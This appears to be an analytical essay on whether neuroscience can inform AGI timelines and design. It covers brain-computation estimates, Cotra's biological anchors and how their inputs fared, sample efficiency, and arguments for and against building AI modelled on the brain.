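The unsure forecaster spreads probability much more evenly than the others do. This forecaster expects AGI later than someone who is sure that nothing is missing, but gives AGI by 2032 about twelve times the probability given by someone who is sure that a hard ingredient is missing.

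So "nobody knows how brains invent" cannot by itself support the conclusion that AGI is many decades away. To reach that conclusion, a sceptic also has to know that an ingredient is missing and that it will be hard to find. The usual evidence for this is that neuroscientists have long looked for the steps by which brains invent and haven't found them. That is some evidence if AI researchers need to know those steps, but it is much weaker if engineers can get the same function by other means, as with the rhythm in the lobster's stomach.

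Because of the gaps in neuroscience, forecasts based on current trends could also predict too late a date for AGI. They roughly assume that AI will keep improving at its past rate. If the brain uses a much better learning method than today's systems do, and somebody works it out, progress could suddenly outpace the trend. People learn language from far fewer words than language models are trained on, so a better method may well exist. Nobody knows whether it would help a machine invent, or how soon anyone might find it.

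## Can the brain supply numbers for an AGI forecast?

Neuroscience can supply rough numbers for an AGI forecast, but they do little to establish when AGI will arrive. Forecasters call a quantity estimated from biology, such as the brain's computation, a biological anchor. The best-known estimate of the brain's computation spans a factor of 10,000. Yet the most influential forecast based on it was wrong mainly because of an input unrelated to the brain. The forecast also depended on the assumption that enough training would produce a system able to invent.

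### How much computation does a brain do?

Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which estimates how many FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software.

Carlsmith relied mostly on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate the signals between brain cells. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, the junctions through which it signals to other cells. That makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical spike, and he assumes that each synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 spike per second on average. Many earlier estimates used about 100, but according to one study he cites, an average of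 only 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Multiplying the number of synapses by the number of spikes each receives per second gives 10^13 to 10^15 events per second. In the simplest model, each event raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition, so the total is 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. But the effect of a real synapse builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and one researcher allows at least 40 FLOP for that alone. A computer must also work out when each neuron fires and how its synapses change as the brain learns. If all this takes 100 FLOP per event, the top of the range rises to 10^17 FLOP/s.

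Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

His other methods are rougher. One starts from a part of the nervous system whose function engineers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. Another uses the minimum energy physically required to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase at most around 10^22 bits per second. The last compares how much information brains and computers move internally. AI Impacts got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s this way, though Carlsmith had not vetted the method.

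Estimates of the computing power needed to imitate the brain depend most on how much biological detail a computer has to include. Carlsmith cites a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom with estimates from 10^15 FLOP/s, for a simplified model of groups of neurons, to 10^43, for the random behaviour of single molecules. Hardly anyone thinks a computer has to simulate single molecules, but neuroscientists cannot yet say how much detail is enough. They can't tell which details of a circuit to leave out without knowing what the circuit is for, and for most of the brain nobody knows. Researchers had mapped the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, by 1986, but in 2020 there was still no simulation that behaved like the real animal in a wide range of situations. Without an account of the brain's algorithms, the hardware estimates are also less reliable.

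Carlsmith also warns that he is estimating what would be enough, not the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows that 100,000 bricks can span the river, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

### The computation in a lifetime

Computers that fast already existed when Carlsmith wrote. A chip costing about $10,000 could do 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would reach his central figure, but nobody had the right software.

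Training an AI model takes far more computation than using it afterwards. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needed about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and a billion times as much to train. A person also learns for years before doing skilled work, so it is natural to compare the computation used to train a model with the computation a brain does during a human upbringing.

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do about 10^24 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, or 20 times as much, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, or 500 times as much. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of Carlsmith's range and adds GPT-3.

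| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | Lifetimes if the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10^15 | Lifetimes at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |

At the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation, GPT-4's training used as much computation as thousands of human lifetimes, and at the high end it used a fifth of one. Grok 4's training used several lifetimes' worth even at the high end, yet the model fell short of doing nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. So if Carlsmith's range is right, a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough to reach that level with Grok 4's training methods.

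That is unsurprising, because a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and may also learn much more from each experience than a model does. A forecaster can allow for this by multiplying the lifetime anchor. If machines need 1,000 times as much computation as people to learn the same things, the anchor becomes 10^27 FLOP, about twice the computation used to train Grok 4. But nobody has measured the right multiplier, so a forecaster could explain away any failed prediction by choosing a larger one.

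### Cotra's anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used figures like these to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford it. Since she did not know which comparison with biology was right, she used several.

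| Anchor | What it estimates | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain while a person grows up, raised to allow for less efficient learning | Machines can learn nearly as well as children, within that allowance |
| Neural network | Cost of training a network that does about as much computation as a brain | Larger networks need more data in the way that today's networks do |
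| Genome | Cost of training a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | Training such a network is like evolution adjusting the genome |
| Evolution | Computation in all the animal brains that led up to humans | Engineers can search at least as efficiently as evolution did |

The neural-network anchor depends heavily on how long a model has to act before it finds out whether it did well. Cotra called this the horizon. The cost of training is roughly

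FLOP per second × seconds per data point × number of data points.

According to a reader's comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), her report gives a median of 22 trillion data points. With Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain and a horizon of one second per data point, training takes 10^15 × 1 × 2.2 × 10^13, or about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. A horizon of an hour raises the total to about 8 × 10^31 FLOP, and a horizon of a year raises it to about 7 × 10^35. The choice of horizon therefore affects the estimate much more than the uncertainty about the brain does.

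The evolution anchor is larger still, at more than 10^40 FLOP, or over 10^16 human lifetimes of computation. Most of that computation took place in nematode worms, because there have been so many of them.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts lists her result as a 10% chance that training would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. It also lists her personal forecast from 2022, which moved the median to 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030.

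### What happened to the inputs

Six years later the blogger Scott Alexander checked the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the inputs with data from Epoch. (Crox was reviewing Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, which kept many of her assumptions.)

The forecasts used "effective compute", which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. More efficient algorithms let companies train an equally good model with less computation. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, because companies used 3.6 times as much computation each year and their algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient.

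Cotra's forecast was fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Its big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by only 30% a year. Cotra had based this mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years. That is an efficiency gain of about 70% a year, but she lowered it because she thought progress on a simple benchmark would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Alexander says later research found the reverse, with faster progress on harder tasks, where researchers had more left to improve. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

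Suppose AI needs twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute, the gap Alexander mentions. If effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, this takes about 22 years, and if it grows 10.7 times a year, about 12. Cotra's model was more complicated, with a range of requirements and a growth rate that changed over time, but this simple version shows why one wrong growth rate can move a forecast by a decade.

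By the same arithmetic, the brain figure seems to matter surprisingly little. Changing Carlsmith's estimate from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s raises the requirement by a factor of 10,000, but with growth of 10.7 times a year, AI companies would cover that increase in about four years, or seven at the slower rate. If growth slows sharply, as it must at some point, an error in the brain figure will shift the forecast by more years.

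Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 for AGI when Crox put Epoch's growth figures into it. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion and considers the record encouraging for forecasting in general. But the match is weak support for the date, because current opinion also depends on how fast AI has recently improved. Data since 2020 have tested the growth rates, but they can't establish whether Cotra was right about how much computation AGI needs until somebody builds AGI.

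### Does the comparison with the brain mean anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. He argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) through imaginary conversations with past forecasters. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second, his estimate for the brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 but did not bring human-level AI.

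Yudkowsky says the arrival date of AGI depends on three things: how much computation people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computation AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first. The requirement falls as knowledge improves, but nobody knows how fast, and we can't work it out from the brain, because the brain evolved without any of that knowledge.

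Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either one uses it.

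He gives some reasons to expect a machine to need less computation than a brain. A neuron can typically fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do many slow things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast chip can simulate many slow processors by working on each in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because some problems require each step to wait for the one before.

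#### The reply that anchors set bounds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim Cotra had not made. Karnofsky thinks biological anchors are useful for bounding the date of AGI but much less useful for pinpointing it. If one expensive route to AGI becomes affordable in 2050, somebody will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by then, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet. A new method therefore makes AGI arrive earlier than the calculation suggests, without making the calculation worthless. Cotra's report makes the same argument, though she treated her median as a central estimate because other obstacles, such as a lack of data, could cause delays.

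Karnofsky also says he would take an energy forecast seriously under certain conditions, such as AI improving steadily as it used more power and showing roughly insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting such conditions than energy does.

This argument seems right but limited. The comparison with the brain's 20 watts shows that a resource two systems share need not predict anything, but it doesn't show that computation predicts nothing. Companies have kept getting better models by using more computation, while nobody would expect a model to improve because its chips wasted more electricity.

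Yudkowsky's answer to the bounding argument is stronger. An upper bound on the computation needed holds only if a method using that much computation would work, and he doubted that it would. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, so this part of his case looks weaker than it did in 2021. However, he was talking about the specific design and training methods of the time, and companies have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. Progress since then is therefore better evidence that more computation works when combined with new methods than that it works alone.

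Even the evolution anchor is not a strict upper bound. It counts the computation in animals' brains, but evolution also needed bodies, food, predators and weather. Rerunning evolution on a computer would mean simulating enough of that world for natural selection to favor intelligence, and nobody knows how much detail that would take.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that Cotra's median fell about 30 years after her report, which fits Platt's law, an old joke among forecasters that strong AI is always 30 years away. Karnofsky disputed how well past forecasts fit the rule, and added that over the last few decades it may have been reasonable to predict that strong AI was a few decades away. The coincidence is a reason to check how an author chose uncertain inputs, but it is not evidence about the inputs.

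### Where invention comes into the calculation

Carlsmith's calculation gives roughly the same result for a brain that invents and one that doesn't, because a mathematician and a person who has never had an original idea have roughly the same number of synapses, firing at roughly the same rate. The result is therefore an estimate of how much hardware could support invention, and the forecaster has to assume that training will supply whatever else invention requires.

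That assumption is safest for the evolution anchor, because evolution did produce inventors from animals that could not invent. It is less safe for the lifetime anchor, because a child inherits whatever evolution contributed, and the 10^24 FLOP figure leaves that contribution out. The neural-network anchor requires assuming that a large enough network will learn to invent from whatever data and rewards its builders can provide.

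The horizon matters here too. Proof checkers respond within seconds, so training a model to prove theorems may need only a short horizon. If a model can learn to judge theories of physics only by seeing how they turn out, which can take years, training would take closer to 10^35 FLOP than 10^28. But it might instead learn by reading about thousands of theories whose outcomes are already known, or by developing good judgement on quick problems and applying it to slow ones, though nobody knows how well that judgement would carry over.

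Models trained with many human lifetimes' worth of computation have produced new proofs, so training can supply at least some of what invention requires. They have a thinner record of choosing problems, perhaps because they need more computation or a different kind of training, or perhaps only because hardly anyone has tested them on it. We can't tell which explanation is right from the amount of computation used in training.

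The totals also leave out the computation that a model uses while working on a problem, so a forecast based only on training could miss much of what an invention requires. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens in their search for the Navier–Stokes result. A model does roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter it uses. If the agents' model used a trillion parameters for each token, a figure chosen only for illustration, the search took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a quarter of what a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would do in a lifetime.

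### Why learning from few examples is a separate question

A learner's sample efficiency is how much it learns from each example. It is easy to confuse with the amount of computation, because the two are connected:

total computation = computation per example × number of examples.

The lifetime anchor treats learners that use the same total compute as the same, even if one is far more sample-efficient. A learner that sees a billion examples and spends 10^15 FLOP on each uses 10^24 FLOP, or one lifetime of compute. So does a learner that sees a trillion examples and spends 10^12 FLOP on each. If the two end up equally capable, the first is 1,000 times as sample-efficient.

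People seem to learn language from far fewer examples than models do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 30 years takes in about 330 million words. Readers commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* discussed an estimate that about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available for training, roughly 10,000 times as much.

Whether people are that much more efficient depends on what counts as an example. One reader estimated that the senses deliver about a million bits per second, or 10^15 bits in 30 years. All that public text comes to only 6 × 10^13 bits, even at a generous 20 bits per token. By this measure, a person gets about 16 times as much data as the model. Much of the sensory data is repetitive, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next, but it could still teach a child a lot about the objects that words refer to.

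Readers also disagreed about whether to count evolution as part of a person's training. One argued that brains are not blank slates, so the amount of human training data is enormous. Another replied, much as Kurzweil did, that the genome is too small to hold most of what an adult knows. But people could still inherit a very good way of learning, which might take up little space in the genome.

Sample efficiency also directly affects Cotra's forecast. She assumed that a model with *N* parameters needs data in proportion to *N*^0.8. A 2022 study of a language model called Chinchilla found that, for the best use of computation, data should grow in proportion to *N*. A model 1,000 times as large would then need 1,000 times as much data, instead of about 250 times. If there isn't enough text, builders can partly compensate with larger models, which tend to learn more from each example but require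 more computation.

In some fields, a machine can make its own examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from about five million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, so the program needed roughly 45 times as many. This hardly mattered, because a computer can play Go very quickly and the rules determine who won. Mathematics with a proof checker is similar. But a biologist who can run only a few experiments a year has to learn a great deal from each one, and a machine that needed 45 times as many would make much slower progress, however much computation it had.

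## Should the builders of general AI take the brain as a guide?

The brain is worth studying for ideas, but builders have no good reason to require a machine to resemble it. Several of the main techniques in AI began with research on brains or animals. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, draws much less on that research, yet language models have produced most of the recent machine inventions.

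People who want AI to return to the brain as a guide mostly expect current systems to fail at physical tasks, continual learning, and long unsupervised projects. By late 2026 those expectations had held up fairly well, though some of the reasoning behind them had not.

### What AI has borrowed so far

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) traces convolutional networks to recordings from single cells in the visual cortex. Some of these cells respond to an edge at one exact place, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. A convolutional network copies both behaviours. It checks every position for a pattern, then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. If four neighbouring positions give 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.0, the network passes on 0.9 whichever position it came from, so it still detects the edge if the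 picture shifts slightly.

Engineers train these networks by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to adjust each connection. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, acknowledges in an interview with Patel (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*) that nobody knows whether the brain does anything similar.

Reinforcement learning began with experiments on animal behaviour. One of its central methods, temporal-difference learning, compares each prediction of reward with the next one. Leaving out a discount for delay, the learner calculates

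error = reward now + new prediction − old prediction.

Suppose a dog has learned that a bell means food, so the bell predicts one unit of reward. A light that predicts nothing at first now comes on before the bell. When the bell rings, the error is 0 (the immediate reward) + 1 (the bell's prediction) − 0 (the light's prediction) = 1, and the learner raises its prediction for the light without waiting for the food. Animals do learn to value a signal this way, and Hassabis and colleagues say the effect was particularly relevant to the method's development.

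Neuroscience then borrowed from AI. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the mathematics in the 1980s, years before anyone connected it with dopamine, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. The article says the same algorithm powers the brain's dopamine system. Marblestone is more careful, writing in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* that the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel the errors in the equation.

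Experience replay has an even more complicated history. DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games stored moments of play and later trained on them again in mixed order. Mixing them kept the program from learning from a run of nearly identical moments, which makes training unstable. The idea came from a theory that the hippocampus records experiences quickly and replays them so that the cortex can learn from them slowly. But researchers had proposed that theory partly to solve a problem with artificial networks, which tend to forget one task when they learn another.

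The transformer is the hardest case to classify. Ren and Xia (2024), in *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence*, list its attention mechanism among methods inspired by human behaviour. *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, disagrees. To work out how much one word matters to another, a transformer multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Both lists depend on the text, whereas in an ordinary layer one of them holds fixed connection strengths, much like synapses. The essay calls multiplying two text-dependent lists awkward to carry out with neurons.

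Attention in AI has a link to brain research, because some early attention models deliberately imitated the way people look at one part of a scene at a time. But the transformer's form of attention has little in common with that process. Transformers also lack the loops that sustain activity in the brain, and they keep track of word order by attaching a position label to each word.

| Technique | What came from research on brains or behaviour | What came from elsewhere |
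|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Filtering and pooling, from recordings in visual cortex | Training by backpropagation |
| Temporal-difference learning | Experiments on how animals learn to expect rewards | The equations, which later helped to explain dopamine |
| Experience replay | A theory of how the hippocampus teaches the cortex | The problem of forgetting in artificial networks |
| Transformers | Artificial neurons and, loosely, the idea of attention | Comparing pairs of words, position labels, working without loops |

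This history probably makes the brain look like a better source of ideas than it is, because people who favour borrowing from it tend to list the successes. A fair assessment would also count the brain-inspired ideas that led nowhere. For example, Hassabis and colleagues describe a network with a separate controller and memory, modelled on theories of human working memory, which could find the shortest route on a subway map. The transformer, which appeared the same year as their paper, has no working memory. It rereads the text so far, including its own output, to produce each new word.

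*Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) notes that AI researchers often rely on neuroscience from decades ago, and describes this as a missed opportunity. It could be one, or recent neuroscience may contain fewer ideas that are simple enough to program.

### The case for following the brain

#### The only working example

Hassabis and colleagues argue that the number of possible designs for a general AI is vast and that very few of them would work. They conclude that builders should look closely at the human brain, the only existing proof that such an intelligence is possible. Builders can use neuroscience to find new methods and to decide which existing ones deserve more effort. If a method performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, builders have a reason to keep improving it.

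They want to borrow from the brain at Marr's computational and algorithmic levels and mostly ignore the hardware. They treat similarity to the brain as a guide, not a requirement, because engineers care about what works.

The argument for taking the brain as a guide was stronger in 2017 than it is now, because builders can now start instead from language models that already prove theorems. The brain remains the only example of the whole range of human abilities, so the argument still applies to whatever abilities those models lack.

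In 2017 the list of what AI lacked included understanding the physical world, learning from a few examples, applying knowledge in unfamiliar settings, and planning by imagining what might happen. Continual learning was another problem, and the review describes a partial solution based on the brain. When an animal learns something, some of the synapses involved become harder to change, which protects the memory. Engineers imitated this by adding a penalty to a network's training:

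penalty = sum of (importance to the old task × change²) over all connections.

Suppose the network could learn a new task by changing either of two connections by 1, and their importance to the old task is 10 and 0.1. The penalty for changing the first is 100 times as large as for changing the second, so the network mostly changes the second. Networks trained this way learned several tasks in turn without getting larger.

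According to Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, no current AI is capable of fully continuous learning. So the 2017 review correctly identified a lasting weakness, although it hasn't stopped AI systems from solving open mathematical problems.

#### The embodied Turing test

Zador and colleagues think AI researchers have concentrated too much on language and games. They propose an *embodied Turing test*, which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. For example, an artificial beaver would have to build a dam. The test can use a simulation or a robot. In 2023, no AI system was close to passing.

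They listed things that machines could not do, such as building a nest, or fetching a chess set from a shelf, setting it up and playing. They also expected AI to struggle in unfamiliar situations. A self-driving car might not understand the danger of a crate falling off a truck unless it had seen one fall, and it might swerve to avoid an empty plastic bag.

They still look right about physical skills. *Pametniji od pacova*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Kurir, reports that ironing clothes and loading a dishwasher remain surprisingly hard to teach to robots, despite huge investment. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles but still sometimes drive in circles for no clear reason, according to the news site Transformer.

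The paper's claim about the order of progress has held up less well. Zador and colleagues argue that abstract thought evolved recently and depends on much older physical skills. They infer that most of the work of building general AI lies in matching animals, and that the step from there to human intelligence would be much smaller. But AI systems proved open conjectures before any robot could match the physical skills of a beaver or a four-year-old child, so at least some abstract reasoning did not require those skills first.

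A defender could plausibly reply that language models got their foundation from text written by people who have bodies. But if models can get that foundation from text, a builder who cares mainly about mathematics or programming doesn't need to build an artificial beaver first.

#### Reward circuits that teach the rest of the brain

Marblestone thinks AI builders have largely mastered how to design networks and how to adjust their connections, but have neglected the goals they train networks to achieve. Companies train language models largely on one simple goal, predicting the next token. He suspects that evolution gave the brain many specific goals, which switch on in different areas and at different ages.

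He draws on Steven Byrnes, who divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, starts out knowing very little and learns throughout life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth. It produces reflexes and the rewards that shape what the learning subsystem learns.

The difficulty is that a fixed circuit has to react to things that evolution could not foresee. A scientist may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a famous colleague, but no gene can specify which neurons will come to represent that colleague. Byrnes proposes that the brain solves the problem with predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone explains them to Patel with the example of a spider:

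1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards a child. The steering subsystem has its own simple visual system, which detects the movement and makes the child flinch.
2. A predictor in the learning subsystem tries to work out which brain activity could have predicted the flinch.
3. The predictor keeps the connections that help and weakens the others. Suppose a flinch follows 30% of the time when the child's concept of a spider is active, but 1% of the time when the concept of a chair is. The connection from "spider" will survive.
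4. Later, somebody tells the child that there is a spider on their back. The concept becomes active, the predictor expects a flinch, and the steering subsystem reacts, although the child has seen nothing.

Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these predictors, including one for how rewarding a thought is overall. If he is right, this could partly explain how people choose problems. Rewards for play and exploration would become attached to more and more abstract ideas, until a mathematician found one conjecture exciting and another dull. Neither Byrnes's proposal nor Marblestone's account of it explains why mathematicians should be more excited by the conjectures that turn out to matter.

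Songbirds provide some of the best evidence that a brain can reward itself for meeting an internal standard. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times, and its dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the remembered one. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. However, an inventor has to judge something without the kind of model that the bird copies.

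Other evidence is less direct. Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as expected if evolution had put detailed instructions there. But these regions also control bodily functions such as breathing and temperature, so they might need many cell types whether or not they teach the cortex. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different parts of a learning centre, which fits the idea of many separate teaching signals. Marblestone calls the theory "very speculative" and says that testing it properly would probably take large brain-mapping projects.

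In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes doesn't expect language models ever to found a company and grow its revenue to $1 billion a year without human help, however much their training improves. He thinks they lack a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that the human cortex has. He also thinks a future system with this core could learn on something like one gaming computer's graphics chip.

The evidence from 2026 is compatible with Byrnes's prediction but doesn't strongly support it. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI's agents, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made no substantial progress on their research questions. Byrnes expects such limits, but we would also see them if language models were improving steadily and couldn't yet do this work. A model founding and running a company by itself would refute him, but for some years the lack of such a company will be little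 evidence that he is right.

#### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks, left Meta to start AMI Labs. In September 2026 he told a Paris audience that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He wants AI to have a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change.

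His favourite illustration is a pencil balanced on a fingertip. A small child knows that it will fall but not in which direction. LeCun's design, called JEPA, is meant to predict the fall and ignore the direction. It turns the present scene and the later scene into short summaries, then learns to predict the second summary from the first:

error = distance between the predicted summary and the actual summary.

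The summaries can leave out unpredictable details. But builders have to prevent the system from giving every scene the same summary, because its error would then always be zero without it having learned anything about the scenes.

LeCun says ChatGPT would try to calculate one precise outcome for the pencil. That is a bit unfair, since a language model assigns probabilities to many possible next tokens. His objection works better for video, where nobody could list every possible next frame.

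It is also unclear how far language models already have world models. The news site Transformer describes two experiments that suggest different answers. In one, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board and used it to play. In the other, models learned to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York even though their internal map contained impossible streets, so a model can predict well without a coherent picture of the world.

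In October 2026 LeCun said that language models are excellent at programming and mathematics, where sequences are more predictable, according to *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. But he said there were no robots that could do a task without any training for it, and no level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere a person can. He noted that a teenager can learn to drive in a matter of hours.

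Most of the machine inventions to date therefore fall outside LeCun's prediction. They are evidence against the claim that language models can't produce anything new, but not against his view. His alternative has made some progress. A robot using Meta's version of JEPA moved objects it had not seen before. But the head of one world-model company compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so these models are a long way from showing that his approach is better.

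LeCun also expects that people will always set the goals and ask the right questions. This prediction is about choosing problems, the area where there is the least evidence about today's AI systems. It goes further than his technical argument supports, because a system that understood the physical world well might learn to ask good questions about it.

These four cases come from overlapping groups of people. LeCun and Marblestone both signed the paper by Zador and colleagues, and so did Matthew Botvinick, who helped write the 2017 review. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if four separate groups had reached the same conclusion.

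### The case for going another way

In 2019 Sutton wrote that, over the history of AI, simple, general methods that use a lot of computation have tended to beat systems built on researchers' own ideas about how thinking works. He called this the *bitter lesson*. Language models seem to be a good example, since companies have made them much better by making them larger.

A rough calculation shows why a builder might not wait for neuroscience. The computation companies use to train AI systems has recently grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a brain-inspired method that halved the computation a system needs would save about half a year, and one that cut it 100-fold would save about three and a half years. If neuroscientists need a decade to find the method, waiting for it makes little sense. But this reasoning holds only if more computation would eventually produce general AI, which LeCun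 and Byrnes deny.

Sutton's lesson is compatible with learning from biology. His own work on temporal-difference learning grew out of research on animals, and that method is general and benefits from more computation. The lesson is a more serious problem for Marblestone's proposal, because hundreds of specific rewards are the sort of detail that engineers might try to write by hand. Marblestone could answer that evolution found those rewards through an enormous search, and builders could run a search of their own.

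The lesson also doesn't imply that language models, which depend on a huge amount of human writing, are the best route. David Silver, who studied under Sutton, has raised over $1 billion for a company that aims to build AI that learns entirely from its own experience, without imitating people. His earlier program AlphaZero mastered several board games this way.

The essay in The Transmitter adds that digital computers can easily do calculations that would be difficult for neurons, such as the attention calculation in transformers, so the best design for a computer may be one that no brain could use. Engineers have returned to designs with loops, partly because transformers use so much energy, but even these often have no clear counterpart in the brain. The essay predicts that AI and neuroscience will keep moving apart and suggests that AI may have more to offer neuroscience than the other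 way round.

Energy efficiency is perhaps the brain's clearest advantage. Zador and colleagues put the energy used to train GPT-3 at over 1,000 megawatt-hours, which would run a 20-watt brain for about 5,700 years. That is a good reason for chip designers to study neurons, which save energy by sending signals rarely. But it is weak evidence that a less efficient machine can't think. Many people can also use the same trained model, so the energy used to train it is shared among them.

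#### What did the Wright brothers learn from birds?

Opponents of copying the brain often point out that aeroplanes don't flap their wings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* describes two DeepMind researchers arguing about this. Andrew Lampinen said that engineers can find solutions quite unlike nature's, and David Pfau replied that the Wright brothers were obsessed with how birds fly.

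The Wright brothers watched birds closely. Wilbur thought that buzzards regained their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers steered their machines by twisting the wings. But decades later Orville said he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning a magic trick from a magician, because you notice how it works only once you know what to look for.

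If Orville remembered correctly, birds mostly confirmed ideas the brothers already had. That confirmation resembles the second benefit Hassabis and colleagues see in neuroscience, and the way dopamine research later supported temporal-difference learning. The birds would still have been useful, because they gave the brothers reason to trust an idea that other evidence had not settled.

Zador and colleagues raised another objection to the analogy in a white paper that The Algorithmic Bridge quotes. Aeronautical engineers don't aim for "bird-level" flight, but many AI researchers aim for human-level intelligence. This is a fair point about AGI in general, since its definition refers to people. It is less relevant to invention, because a new proof is valuable whether or not a person could have found it the same way.

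The essay argues that engineers could depart from the design of birds only because they had a science of air and forces that applied to birds and aeroplanes alike. Because intelligence has no such science yet, the essay concludes that AI left neuroscience too early and that trying to reach AGI through benchmarks, trial and error and more computation is futile. That science is still missing, but trial and error has since produced results that mathematicians take seriously, so builders can evidently make some progress without it.

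### Do mechanisms from the brain make AI more creative?

The most useful evidence would come from building the same AI system with and without a mechanism from the brain. Both versions should use the same model and the same amount of computation, since extra attempts can look like extra creativity. If each idea has a 5% chance of being excellent, at least one of ten will be excellent about 40% of the time. A system that writes ten ideas and picks the best can therefore beat one that writes a single idea, even if its way of picking has nothing to do with the brain.

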